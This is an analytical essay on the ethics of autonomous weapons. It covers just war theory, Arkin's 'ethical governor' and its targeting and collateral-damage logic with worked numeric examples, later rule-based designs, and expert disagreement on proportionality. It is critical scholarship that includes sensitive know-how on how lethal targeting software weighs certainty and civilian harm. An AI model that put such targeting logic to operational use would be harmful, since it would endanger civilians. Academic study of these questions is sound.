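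Waldron's point about fear and confusion has less force for a machine, which could apply a longer rulebook than a frightened private could, perhaps one that included each target's degree of responsibility. But information about responsibility is hard to get, even though armies collect data on individuals. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) cites a figure of more than 1.1 million people whose biometric data American forces gathered in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2011. Such data can identify A's conscript, but it can't show that officers threatened his family.

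Reciprocity is still just as necessary, because people on both sides still bear the consequences. If B's drones began killing A's scientists at home, A would have a motive and a precedent for killing B's. Machines could weaken some existing bargains, though. If a state sends no soldiers, the enemy can't take any prisoner, so the state has less self-interest in treating enemy prisoners well.

If McMahan's court existed, autonomous weapons could follow its rulings very reliably. One signal could disable the attack functions of every such weapon on the side the court ruled against, and nobody would have to persuade an army to stop. But a government planning an invasion wouldn't buy weapons with that switch, and one expecting to be invaded would worry that a mistaken ruling or a hacker could disable its weapons. The United Nations Security Council can already name an aggressor, but any of its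 five permanent members can veto the decision.

The case of the woman with the implanted device, however, suggests that autonomous weapons would widen the gap between deep morality and the law. An autonomous weapon is in her position, except that it has no life or rights, so defenders may destroy it freely. McMahan's reasoning about the villain then applies to the people who built and launched the weapon. As machines replace soldiers, more of the people responsible for an unjust attack will be civilians in offices and laboratories, most of whom the law protects.

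### Did soldiers accept being killed by machines?

Some philosophers who accept moral equality think it rules out autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, begin with a general duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, because those institutions protect other people's rights. Soldiers can't protect their own people if every enemy soldier keeps a right not to be attacked, so soldiers on each side give up that right to the other side's soldiers, within the rules of war. This agreement is a model of what volunteers take on when they enlist, not something they sign, and it covers only the forces of "basically just states". Skerker and his co-authors leave conscripts for another argument.

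They then argue that a person can give up a right only to someone capable of bearing duties in return. That someone must recognise moral rules as moral and understand what a life is worth to the person living it. They think a machine can't do this, since it has no projects of its own and no death to fear. Enemy soldiers have therefore never given a machine permission to kill them, and the officer who launches it can't pass on his own permission. They compare him to an accountant whose client has let him see her financial records, but who may not send them to another firm.

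This separates autonomous weapons from other ways of killing at a distance. An officer who fires a missile from a submarine never sees the people it kills, but he has chosen the target and can understand what he has done.

One objection is a dilemma. A simple machine is only a tool, so the officer who uses it does the killing. A machine good enough to follow the rules of war must understand moral reasons, so soldiers could give up rights to it after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple machines but reject the rest. Soldiers break the rules because they misread facts, such as mistaking a camera for a gun, react too slowly, or judge wrongly. A machine could outperform them by avoiding the first two kinds of error, without understanding anything about morality.

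The concession oddly implies that a careful weapon that picked out combatants and recognised surrender would wrong enemy soldiers in this particular way, while a crude one that kills whoever trips it would not, so engineers would introduce the wrong by improving the weapon. The accountant comparison is also disputable, because an accountant may run his client's records through software without asking whether she has given up any rights to the software. Skerker and his co-authors think the weapon is more like the other firm, since it selects the target itself. Someone who agrees with Heller that people make the decision when they set the targeting rules will think it is more like the software.

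They want only to explain why many people find the idea of killing by robot grotesque, and they say the argument doesn't settle whether every use of such weapons is wrong. One of the three doesn't feel that being killed by a robot is worse than being killed by a terrorist.

A revisionist would reject the agreement. McMahan imagines a young Pole who enlists in 1939 to resist the German invasion. He puts on a uniform to draw fire away from civilians, not to give the invaders permission to shoot him. If he kept his right to life, a German rifleman who shoots him violates it, and so would a German machine. The invaders are liable to attack because of what they are doing, whatever weapon the Poles use. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defend autonomous weapons from within just war theory. They mainly ask whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly.

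### Making war easier to start

Other critics object on jus ad bellum grounds that these weapons would lower the threshold for war. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022) collect several versions of this claim in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*. The roboticist Noel Sharkey calls the count of body bags coming home one of the greatest inhibitors of military action. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, fears that robots would make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation into war.

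Heather Roff applies the worry even to a country defending itself. As Phillips reports her argument, a government weighing a war has to count every harm it can foresee, including those after the first round of fighting. Using autonomous weapons would embitter the enemy, make a settlement harder and set off an arms race, so even a defensive war fought with them would be disproportionate. Phillips replies that any advantage in war breeds resentment, and that leaders must still try peaceful means first. He also expects large democracies to have enough oversight to prevent most abuses. That looks optimistic given how much oversight the American government removed in 2025.

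Blanchard and Taddeo, whose research the British Ministry of Defence funded, think ad bellum principles are the wrong tool for judging autonomous weapons. They argue that nobody can calculate the costs of a series of future wars. A precise weapon doesn't make a war proportionate, because proportionality depends on what that particular war is for. A leader who goes to war too early violates the principle of last resort whatever weapons he has, so the fault is his. They also argue that new weapons change what war is, so comparing the number of wars before and after their introduction is misleading.

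They are right that last resort is a test for leaders, not weapons. But if a weapon predictably tempts leaders to go to war before exhausting the alternatives, a parliament has a good reason not to buy it. How strong that reason is depends on whether safer ways of fighting have led to more wars. Neither Phillips nor Blanchard and Taddeo offer data on that, though Blanchard and Taddeo do mention Walzer's criticism of NATO's high-altitude bombing in Kosovo, which protected aircrews by shifting risk onto civilians.

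Phillips thinks proper authority is the more serious problem. He imagines a system that watches for threats in peacetime, detects a planned attack and strikes the group behind it before anyone in government can respond. The system follows every rule on conduct, but it isn't clear who went to war. Citizens should be able to veto a war fought in their name, and so should the people it is meant to help (Kuwaitis could have objected to their rescue in 1991), but the system strikes before either group can do so.

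The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh takes the opposite view, that machines could be unbiased enforcers of the law. Phillips grants that a competent machine would probably not have started the Iraq War, and leaves open whether the authority requirement should give way. But Phillips's objection applies only to weapons that can begin hostilities. A state can avoid it by barring them from attacking until a person with the authority to start the conflict has done so.

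### Instructions a weapon could use

A weapon can apply the traditional theory because that theory depends mostly on features a sensor might detect, such as uniforms, arms and conduct, and applies the same rules to both armies. Even these features are hard to turn into code. To apply McMahan's theory, the weapon would also need a judgment on whether the war is just, which its owner would supply, and a measure of each target's responsibility, which nobody has. The weapon should therefore follow the law where the law and moral theory conflict, a conclusion that McMahan's own reasons support.

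He does accept that breaking a convention could occasionally be right, even after counting the damage to respect for it, but he warns that people easily deceive themselves about such cases. That is a good reason not to write the exception into software, because a mistaken exception would be in every copy of the weapon, while a soldier who deceives himself breaks the rule once.

If McMahan is right about deep morality, following the law would result in serious wrongs. A's weapons would kill B's defenders, who have done nothing to lose their right to life, and B's weapons would kill the frightened conscript at the fuel depot but spare the scientist.

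B could still use part of the revisionist theory to spare some people whom the law lets it kill, while respecting all of the law's protections. Its weapon could warn the conscripts at the depot and give them time to leave before destroying the fuel. McMahan asks soldiers to accept more danger for the sake of such men, and by using a machine, B would often risk equipment instead of lives. The law permits this restraint, and A could copy it without harming anyone. But A might disguise its elite troops as conscripts, and a delay could get B's people killed if the depot's guards were about to fire on them.

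None of this helps B's defenders against A's machines. McMahan thinks nobody should fight unless they are confident that the war is just, and in A that duty would fall on the people who write the software, load the weapons and order the launch.

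## Can the rules of war be written as a program?

For an autonomous weapon to follow the law and its orders, someone has to put both into a form that software can apply. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the fullest early design. In 2006 he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. By 2009 his group had a prototype, which he called an ethical governor.

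Arkin named his governor after the one on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. Arkin's governor is separate software between the program that controls a robot and the robot's weapons. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor checks the proposal against coded rules and allows, changes or blocks it. It doesn't look for targets or plan missions.

### Why Arkin expected robots to do better

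In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin claims that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, so that fewer civilians would die, though he doesn't expect robots to be perfectly ethical. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it isn't sure about a target. It also has no fear or anger. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources before firing. Designers could also keep robots from fitting new information to an expectation, a human habit that Arkin thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could report any crimes it recorded, and its presence might deter some.

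Most of his evidence concerns soldiers' failings, including the Army surveys of misconduct in Iraq. It suggests that a machine would not have to be perfect to do better than soldiers, but it doesn't show that any machine does. The points about fear and anger apply mainly to deliberate crimes. The Vincennes crew and Ramos's platoon misidentified the people they faced. If a calm robot made such mistakes more often than soldiers do, it could kill more civilians overall.

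Arkin even lists soldiers' reluctance to kill among their failings. He cites a Second World War study of 400 men, which found that only 15% had fired at enemy positions although 80% had the chance. Historians have since disputed the study. Some of the men who didn't fire may have been sparing lives, so a machine that lacked their reluctance would not necessarily be more humane.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) takes the opposite view, that fully autonomous robots would be unable to meet the law's standards on distinction, proportionality and necessity.

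### A rule stored as data

The governor stores each rule as a record with several fields. The table below is a condensed version of the record for cultural property in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Short description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Bars attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
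| Status | Active |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The program evaluates only the logical form. If the software has identified a target close to a cultural landmark, the prohibition applies and the weapon may not fire. The descriptions show the operator why the governor blocked an attack.

The rule changed when the programmers translated it. The full description protects the buildings themselves, but the code forbids an attack on anything near one. The coded rule would have stopped Deptula's aircrews from dropping cement-filled bombs on missile launchers beside mosques. It also has no exception for cultural buildings that the enemy uses for fighting, which can lose their protection under the law. Someone still has to decide how many metres count as "near".

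The prototype stores the law of war in long-term memory, which stays the same from mission to mission, and changing it requires permission from two people. It stores the rules of engagement for each mission in short-term memory. This arrangement makes sense because rules of engagement change more often than the law of war.

Arkin set out to encode only part of the law of war. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he said the governor should work only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He would also restrict it to high-intensity fighting or wars between states, and keep it out of counterinsurgency. But much of his evidence that soldiers need replacing comes from surveys from a counterinsurgency, where his own limits would rule the governor out.

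### From sensor data to a shot

A rule about landmarks can't be applied directly to a camera image, so the governor first turns sensor data, maps and intelligence into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (where the orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It re-evaluates these statements each time the control program proposes an attack.

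The recognition software assigns each possible target to a class, such as combatant, and scores how certain the match is. People choose a threshold before the mission. If the score reaches that threshold, the program treats the statement "target discriminated" as true.

The procedure runs only while the weapon has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a separate program that establishes responsibility before the mission starts. The governor then goes through four steps.

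1. It checks the identification. If the score is below the threshold, the weapon does not fire, though the robot could move to get a better view.
2. It checks the prohibitions. One that applies is enough to block the attack. If the reason is that the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem and replans.
3. It looks for an obligation to fire. At least one active order must require this attack, or the robot continues its mission without firing.
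4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with acceptable harm. If it finds them, the weapon fires.

In the 2009 version of the search, the program begins with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects positions that would break a prohibition and chooses the remaining one with the lowest estimated harm. If the harm is still too high, it switches to a less effective weapon and repeats the search. If it runs out of weapons, it holds fire.

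A table sets the most collateral damage allowed, based on a person's rating of the target's military importance from 1 to 5. It allows none for a target rated 1, a low level for a 2, a medium level for a 3 or 4, and a high level for a 5. The designers made up these limits for the demonstration. A target rated 5 could never fail the test, because the table has no category above "high", but the legal rule doesn't exempt important targets in this way.

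The order of the search also matters, because the program stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable. It finds the least harmful position for that weapon, but not necessarily the least harmful weapon. A smaller weapon that the program never tests might destroy the target without hurting anyone, and the duty of precaution would require an attacker to consider it.

### A worked case

Suppose a drone with this governor is above the mortar team near the clinic. The numbers here are invented, and harm means expected civilian deaths.

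| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the three people are a mortar crew | 0.93 | Computed by the recognition software |
| Certainty required to fire | 0.90 | Chosen by a person before the mission |
| Harm from release positions A, B and C | 6, 2 and 1 | Computed by the governor from weapon and population data that people supply |
| Most harm allowed for this target | 3 | Chosen by people, through the target's rating and the table of limits |

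Since 0.93 is above 0.90, the program treats the three as identified. Suppose no prohibition applies and the orders require attacks on mortar crews. Position A is over the ceiling, which leaves B and C. The program picks C because it has the lowest harm, and the drone fires.

Suppose that a bomb released from C would damage an empty storeroom at the clinic. A prohibition on damaging medical buildings rules out C, so the drone releases it from B instead, and the expected number of civilian deaths rises from 1 to 2. A commander might prefer to lose the storeroom than to risk the extra death, but the program can't make that choice because its designers made prohibitions absolute.

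The arithmetic is easy, but the result depends heavily on two numbers that people chose, the threshold and the ceiling. With a threshold of 0.95, the same evidence would lead to no attack. With a ceiling of zero, the program would reject all three positions and try a smaller weapon. The ceiling resembles the old American cut-off values, except that a senior officer could approve a strike above the cut-off, while the governor blocks any strike above the ceiling.

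The program also leaves some of the doubt about the target out of its calculation. If the score is accurate, there is a 7% chance that the three people are not a mortar crew. An attack that kills them all would then add 3 × 0.07 = 0.21 expected civilian deaths, which makes the total from C 1.21 instead of 1. But once the score passes the threshold, the program treats "target discriminated" as true and omits the 0.21. The omission makes little difference to the total when the target is three people. For a gathering of fifty, who are either all fighters or all civilians, the same 7% would mean 3.5 expected civilian deaths, which is over the ceiling even without the bystanders.

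### When the estimate is wrong

An attack can kill more civilians than the software predicted. Arkin's group designed another component for this, the ethical adaptor, which keeps a running score called "guilt". Arkin and colleagues are clear that the robot doesn't feel anything. After an attack, the software compares the damage it can observe with the estimate. If the damage is well above the estimate, the score rises by:

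guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted count of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties above the permitted number, and excess damage to civilian buildings, plus an adjustment based on operators' input. θ is a threshold people set at the start of the mission, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that can be smaller on more important missions. Once the total passes a maximum, the robot can't fire again until people review what happened. An operator may be able to override this restriction by explicitly taking responsibility.

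Suppose the attack from position C kills four civilians instead of one, which is one more than the ceiling of 3. If each item has a weight of 1 and there is no adjustment, β is 5. With θ at 1 and a at 0.5, the guilt is 2, which would lock the weapon if the maximum were 1.5. On a more important mission, with a at 0.25, the same four deaths produce a guilt of 1, and the drone can attack again.

The discount has some justification, since losing a weapon matters more on an important mission. But if a drone's estimates are bad, the mission's importance doesn't make them any less likely to be bad the next time. Arkin and colleagues also say the designer assigned the weights in their version arbitrarily.

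### Two simulated missions

The group tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. The designers set the control program to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

In one scenario, which Arkin and colleagues based loosely on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the rule in the table applied. The governor blocked the attack and reported that rule as the reason.

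Most people would probably want that result, but it depended on someone deciding that a cemetery belonged with the religious buildings and historic monuments in the rule's description. The mourners played no part in the block. If the same funeral had been held in an open field, the cultural rule would not have applied, and the result would have depended on how many civilians the software counted.

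In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. The drone had a stored order to engage enemy convoys. The governor rejected a release position where the bomb would have damaged the hospital, and eventually chose one that spared both buildings. The bomb might still kill the people in the taxi, which the program permitted because the limits for this target allowed a little collateral damage.

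The drone used a GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb. In the prototype's hypothetical weapon data, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could harm civilians up to 20 feet away. The published search stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it would not have gone on to test whether a Hellfire could spare the taxi. A commander would have to consider the missile, but might reject it as too weak.

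The simulations showed that the program could apply its rules in the right order and withhold fire when one of them required it. The group assumed accurate identification, so the simulations didn't show whether a real drone could tell soldiers from civilians. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues described telling them apart as "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", although they expected machines to surpass people eventually. No soldiers faced the same scenarios, so the tests provide no evidence that robots would behave better than soldiers. Arkin told Weng that the prototype was a proof of concept, not meant for use in the field.

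*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects mainly to the problem of identification, because a person or machine has to classify a situation before any coded rule can apply to it. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2012, but recognising objects isn't enough to settle every classification. To decide about the girl with the goats, a program would need to determine whether a statement such as "target is taking a direct part in hostilities" is true. The rule that uses the statement could be one line long, but the code that determines whether it is true would have to handle all the disputed law about lookouts, children and purpose.

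### How much of the governor is just war theory?

The search for the least harmful release position comes from just war theory. The traditional doctrine of double effect permits an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the attacker doesn't intend their deaths or use them as a means, and if the good achieved is great enough. Walzer considered this too lenient, since a commander can easily say that he didn't mean to kill anyone but the enemy. He added a second intention, requiring the attacker to try to reduce the harm to civilians and to accept some danger to himself in doing so.

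Arkin's program implements the first half of that requirement by searching for a position with less harm, but it leaves out most of the second half. The published algorithm has no setting for how much extra danger the drone or a nearby patrol should accept. Its harm estimate also includes friendly casualties, so someone has to decide whether a soldier's death counts as much as a civilian's. Walzer's principle would not supply either value. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a US Navy-funded study, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) ask how close soldiers must go to a target to protect civilians, and whether a bomber with precision weapons may stay high and safe. They find no clear answer in Walzer.

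The rest of the governor comes mainly from law and orders. Treaties protect hospitals, cultural property, civilians and the wounded. A mission's orders set the kill zones, the kinds of target and the obligations to fire. Even the search could have come from the legal duty of precaution.

In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin says that just war theory is the agreed basis for ethical behaviour on the battlefield. But his program contains little of the theory beyond what is already in the law, and it adopts the traditional side of the main dispute without discussion. The governor has no input for whether the war is just, so an invader's drone and a defender's would run the same code. McMahan would accept this equal treatment as law but not as a full account of who may be killed.

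The design combines two kinds of moral reasoning. Arkin and colleagues describe the prohibitions as protecting rights, which nothing can outweigh, and the search as utilitarian, because it compares the consequences of different options. This division is why the program in the clinic example would save a storeroom even though that raises the expected number of deaths.

### Firing only when obliged

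The third step differs from ordinary rules of engagement, which mostly permit force without requiring it, so a soldier can still decide not to shoot. The governor has no category for attacks that are merely permitted. The weapon fires if there is an obligation to fire and the attack passes the other tests, and otherwise it does not fire.

Arkin wanted each attack to originate with a person, and he writes in the UNODA chapter that the obligation to attack has to come from a human commander. The governor would therefore not kill the girl with the goats unless someone had ordered attacks on scouts.

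The disadvantage is that a commander has to turn permissions into duties before knowing the circumstances. "You may attack convoys" lets a pilot spare one because its drivers look like frightened conscripts, but "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does not. A single matching obligation is enough to require an attack, so this broad order covers every convoy the drone meets in the kill zone. A careful commander could write narrower orders, but would have to think of the exceptions in advance. Shany and Shereshevsky's fear that machines will use all the force the law allows would then come true for any target that an order covers.

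A designer could add a third category for attacks that are lawful but optional, and have a person decide whether to carry them out. This would restore some discretion, but decisions would be slower and would require a working radio link.

The governor's caution also depends on who builds it. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* points out that Arkin's robots default to not firing when uncertain, and that another military could choose a different default.

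### Rules, learning or both

The governor is what Lin and colleagues call a top-down design, in which the designers start with rules or a moral theory and work out how a machine could apply them. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from experience, somewhat as a child does, through rewards for behaviour that people approve of. A hybrid combines some fixed rules with learning.

Lin and colleagues find problems with relying only on programmed moral principles or only on machine learning. Rules can't cover every situation, and a machine that follows them rigidly may do something terrible in circumstances its programmers didn't foresee. The machine also has to recognise when a rule applies. A robot ordered to prevent harm to people would have to understand that a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier is not about to attack him. Utilitarian calculation is difficult because nobody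 can compute all the consequences of an action in the time available. A learning machine may adapt better to new situations, but it has no rules to fall back on when its experience doesn't cover them. The neural networks that Lin and colleagues considered also produced no explanation for their choices.

They prefer a hybrid approach and connect it with virtue ethics, the view that morality is mainly about good character. A robot would learn reliable habits suited to a military role, and fixed standards would help people check its conduct. Machine learning in 2008 was far too crude for this. For the near term, they recommend programming the law of war and rules of engagement as a proxy for full morality, which is close to what Arkin was building.

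They justify the proxy by saying that the law and the orders make clear what is legal. But elsewhere they say that people will probably disagree about how to interpret the law in a specific situation, and that general moral principles will be needed when duties conflict. The second view fits the clinic case better, since the law doesn't define how much risk to the patients is too much.

Arkin deliberately left learning out of the military version. He told Weng he feared that a robot in the field would start to generalise about which targets it could attack. He accepted learning after a mission, since people could then check the result. Today's language models learn before deployment, and from far more material than a robot on patrol could gather, so whether they could supply the judgement his rules lack is a separate question.

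### What later designers have kept

Arkin's military project ended around 2010. Other designers, mostly of civilian machines, have since adopted its basic structure, in which a separate component checks proposed actions against explicit rules. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits his group with the first working example of ethical machine reasoning. Arkin later adapted the structure for a small robot that helps people with Parkinson's disease get along with their carers, using rules from occupational therapy instead of the law of war.

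Several groups changed how the check works. At the US Naval Postgraduate School, researchers checked an underwater vehicle's plan before the mission and monitored the vehicle for violations during it, such as entering forbidden areas. A group in Bristol added a component that predicts the consequences of each option. British researchers also used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, to check that an aircraft's software picks the most ethical plan available. Such a proof would have been useful for checking the governor's reasoning, but it could not show that the people in the camera were soldiers. Arkin surveyed this work in 2017 and thought that battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away".

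Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) drew more on moral theory than Arkin had. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, they wrote the doctrine in a formal logic and used it to run simulated scenarios. Arkin's program represents a good intention only as a search for less damage. A full version of the doctrine must distinguish harm that is a means to a goal from harm that is a side effect, so two attacks with the same expected deaths could get different verdicts.

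Designers have also found better ways to write exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules with "hedge clauses", each of which replaces the normal response under a stated condition. If several clauses apply, the last one takes priority. A cultural property rule written this way could require the weapon to hold fire near a mosque unless the enemy is launching missiles from beside it, in which case the weapon would ask a commander to approve an attack without explosives. Someone would still have to think of the exception in advance, and Deptula had to invent his on the spot.

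*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes a later guilt score, a running measure called "mechanical guilt", as part of a system that judges a machine's behaviour over time instead of one action at a time. Arkin's governor judged each attack separately, but his adaptor already added up guilt across a mission, so the idea is less new than a comparison with the governor alone suggests.

The weak point of such programs is still recognizing when a rule applies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers weapons with built-in limits that would reassure a rival state, and mentions the ethical governor as a precedent. It identifies the main unsolved problem as turning the limits into signals that a weapon can act on. Those signals must also withstand deception by the enemy and by the weapon's own operator. An enemy who knew about Arkin's cultural rule could protect its convoys by parking them beside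 cemeteries, and an operator could get around the rule by deleting cemeteries from the map.

The most direct military descendant is *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal from November. It would turn rules of engagement, targeting directives and the commander's intent into legal clauses that a machine runs and a legal officer reviews. For some classes of attack, each designated officer would have a separately run legal check, and the weapon could fire only if every check returned permission. This would prevent one hacked or faulty component from authorising force by itself. The requirement is stricter than the governor's, where a single program makes the final check. But the proposal applies the commander's judgement to each engagement "at the speed of the system", so the commander must have written that judgement down beforehand, as with Arkin's obligations. The proposal's fictional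 example is a search and rescue drone, and it leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

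## Does moral judgement in war go beyond any set of rules?

Arkin's governor and its successors need someone to write down beforehand what a commander would otherwise judge on the spot. Designers can add exceptions as they discover them, and better software can recognise more situations. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that such improvements will never be enough. Their first argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes do wrong. Their second is that even a machine that never did wrong would not act for the right reasons. They wanted objections that a better sensor could never remove and that would not count equally against driverless cars.

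### When the rules run out

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a blog post by the legal scholar John Danaher, puts the first argument in three steps:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

Moral judgement is codifiable if someone can state it in full as a finite set of rules that a person or machine could apply without any further moral judgement. Purves and his co-authors base an objection to autonomous weapons on the claim that it is not codifiable, together with a requirement they find in just war theory that whoever chooses targets in war must be a moral agent, able to understand moral reasons and respond to them.

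The second step comes from moral philosophy. In a 1979 essay on virtue, John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". He took the idea from Aristotle, who thought that general statements about how to behave hold only for the most part. On McDowell's view, a good person has learned to see what a situation calls for without consulting rules in her head, and any rules she can state are rough summaries of what she sees.

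Jonathan Dancy goes further with moral particularism, the view that good judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all, because the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. Saving soldiers' lives usually counts in favour of an attack, but it counts against the attack if those soldiers are on their way to massacre a village.

Many philosophers who believe in general principles accept that people need judgement to apply them. This claim is weaker than Dancy's but matters more for weapons. The rule "Never make an attack whose civilian harm would be excessive" may have no exceptions, so a rulebook containing it could be complete, but software still couldn't apply the rule without some way to tell what is excessive.

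Arkin's ban on attacks near cultural property fails in the way McDowell predicts, since it would have prohibited Deptula's use of concrete bombs. But one bad rule doesn't prove that every possible set of rules would fail, and McDowell appeals to plausibility rather than proof. Danaher also finds it plausible that moral judgement goes beyond any set of rules, but he isn't certain.

Even if McDowell is right, a rule-following machine will go wrong in some cases, but not necessarily often. Danaher imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and misreads the scene, and so attacks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine without moral judgement does so 5% of the time. The numbers are invented, but in such a case anyone who would still send the soldier needs a reason other than accuracy.

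### Learning from examples

Purves and his co-authors spend little time on the first step of their argument, that a machine needs codified morality. Danaher thinks this is the weak step. With machine learning, programmers give the machine a large set of sample cases and a statistical method for finding patterns in them, rather than writing the moral principles themselves.

An ability that nobody can write down as rules may still be learnable from examples. Most people can recognise a friend's face but cannot state a rule for doing it, and software has learned to recognise faces from photographs. McDowell's good person also learns her judgement from examples, through upbringing and practice.

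The argument works only if "codifiable" means the same thing in both steps. A trained network is still a program, so its millions or billions of numbers could be counted as rules. If they are, the second step is unsupported, because McDowell was writing about principles that people can state and understand, and he gives no reason to think that a huge table of numbers couldn't reproduce a good person's judgements. If the numbers don't count as rules, the first step is false, because a machine could have learned moral judgement without a code.

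Purves and his co-authors also claim that a computer could never have whatever judgement requires. They don't decide what that is, but it might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge. They say their conclusion holds for all future AI "into perpetuity". Danaher replies that claims about what AI can't do in principle tend to be disproved. Machine learning has advanced enormously since then, mostly by acquiring skills that nobody knew how to write as instructions.

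Moral judgement is harder to learn this way, though, because the answers are harder to check. A photograph of a face shows a particular person, so someone can check the software's answer. In moral cases, people have to supply the answers and can check them only by asking more people. If those people disagree, the designers have to choose whose answers the machine learns.

### How many civilians is a headquarters worth?

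Proportionality is a good test of how much people disagree, because just war theory and the law both include it but neither sets a numerical threshold. Analysts can estimate civilian deaths, but the military advantage weighed against them has no natural unit. It might be a destroyed radar, a delayed offensive or a safer road.

Suppose two officers rate targets on a scale of military value from 0 to 10. Both rate an enemy headquarters at 10 and a small air base at 4, and both use the same formula:

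permitted civilian deaths = k × military value

The first officer sets k at 5 and would accept up to 50 deaths for the headquarters and 20 for the base. The second sets k at 50 and would accept up to 500 and 200. They agree on the facts, the value of each target and the formula. Each can sincerely claim to follow the principle of proportionality, because the principle does not determine k.

People can still compare two things that have no common unit, though the comparison is difficult in cases between the extremes. Hardly anyone would kill a thousand civilians to remove one sentry, or let an invasion succeed to avoid a single accidental death.

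De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether experts agree on these cases. Three of the researchers gave detailed figures in a Hebrew report, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*. The team questioned 1,483 people: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American or Israeli officers, and 960 ordinary Americans.

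Each participant read about two attacks in random order, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. In both scenarios, there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who thought the target was legitimate then chose one of four answers: the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, permissible for almost any number of civilian deaths, permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to fill in, or they had no reasoned answer. The table covers those who gave a number.

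| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Middle half of answers | Air base: median limit | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Ordinary Americans | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

A quarter of the academics would have accepted at most 50 deaths for the headquarters, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. The extremes were much further apart. The officers' median for the headquarters was 50, but a few very large answers raised their average to 11,448.

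The experts seemed to understand the principle. They chose "no civilians" or "almost any cost" less often than ordinary Americans did. On average, academics and officers also accepted significantly more deaths for the more valuable target. (The officers' median answer was the same for both targets, but the researchers compared each person's two answers.) So the experts resemble the two officers with the formula, who agree that a headquarters is worth more than an air base but disagree on how many deaths either would justify. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

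Experience and academic field don't explain the spread. Statman and colleagues found no real difference between lawyers, philosophers and other academics, or between officers with and without combat experience. Nationality did matter, since Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American ones.

Statman and colleagues conclude that the principle of proportionality may not protect civilians even when both sides try to follow it. That is a fair worry about the middle cases, but their figures suggest more agreement at the extremes. At least three quarters of the academics who gave a number would permit the attack on the headquarters if it would kill 10 civilians, and at least three quarters would forbid it if it would kill 1,000. The law prohibits excessive harm but doesn't require anyone to name an exact maximum, so experts might agree more when judging a particular attack. They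 might also agree more if they knew what destroying the headquarters would achieve.

The results still weaken the claim that no machine could match human judgement. There may be a correct limit for the headquarters that no rule can state, but then most of these experts didn't find it, since their answers differ by a factor of ten or more. Or any limit within a wide range may be acceptable, in which case a machine can use one of them without error. Either way, someone has to choose the limit. A machine trained on these academics' answers would probably accept more deaths at the headquarters than one trained on the officers' answers, and training it only on Israeli officers' answers would probably lower the limit further.

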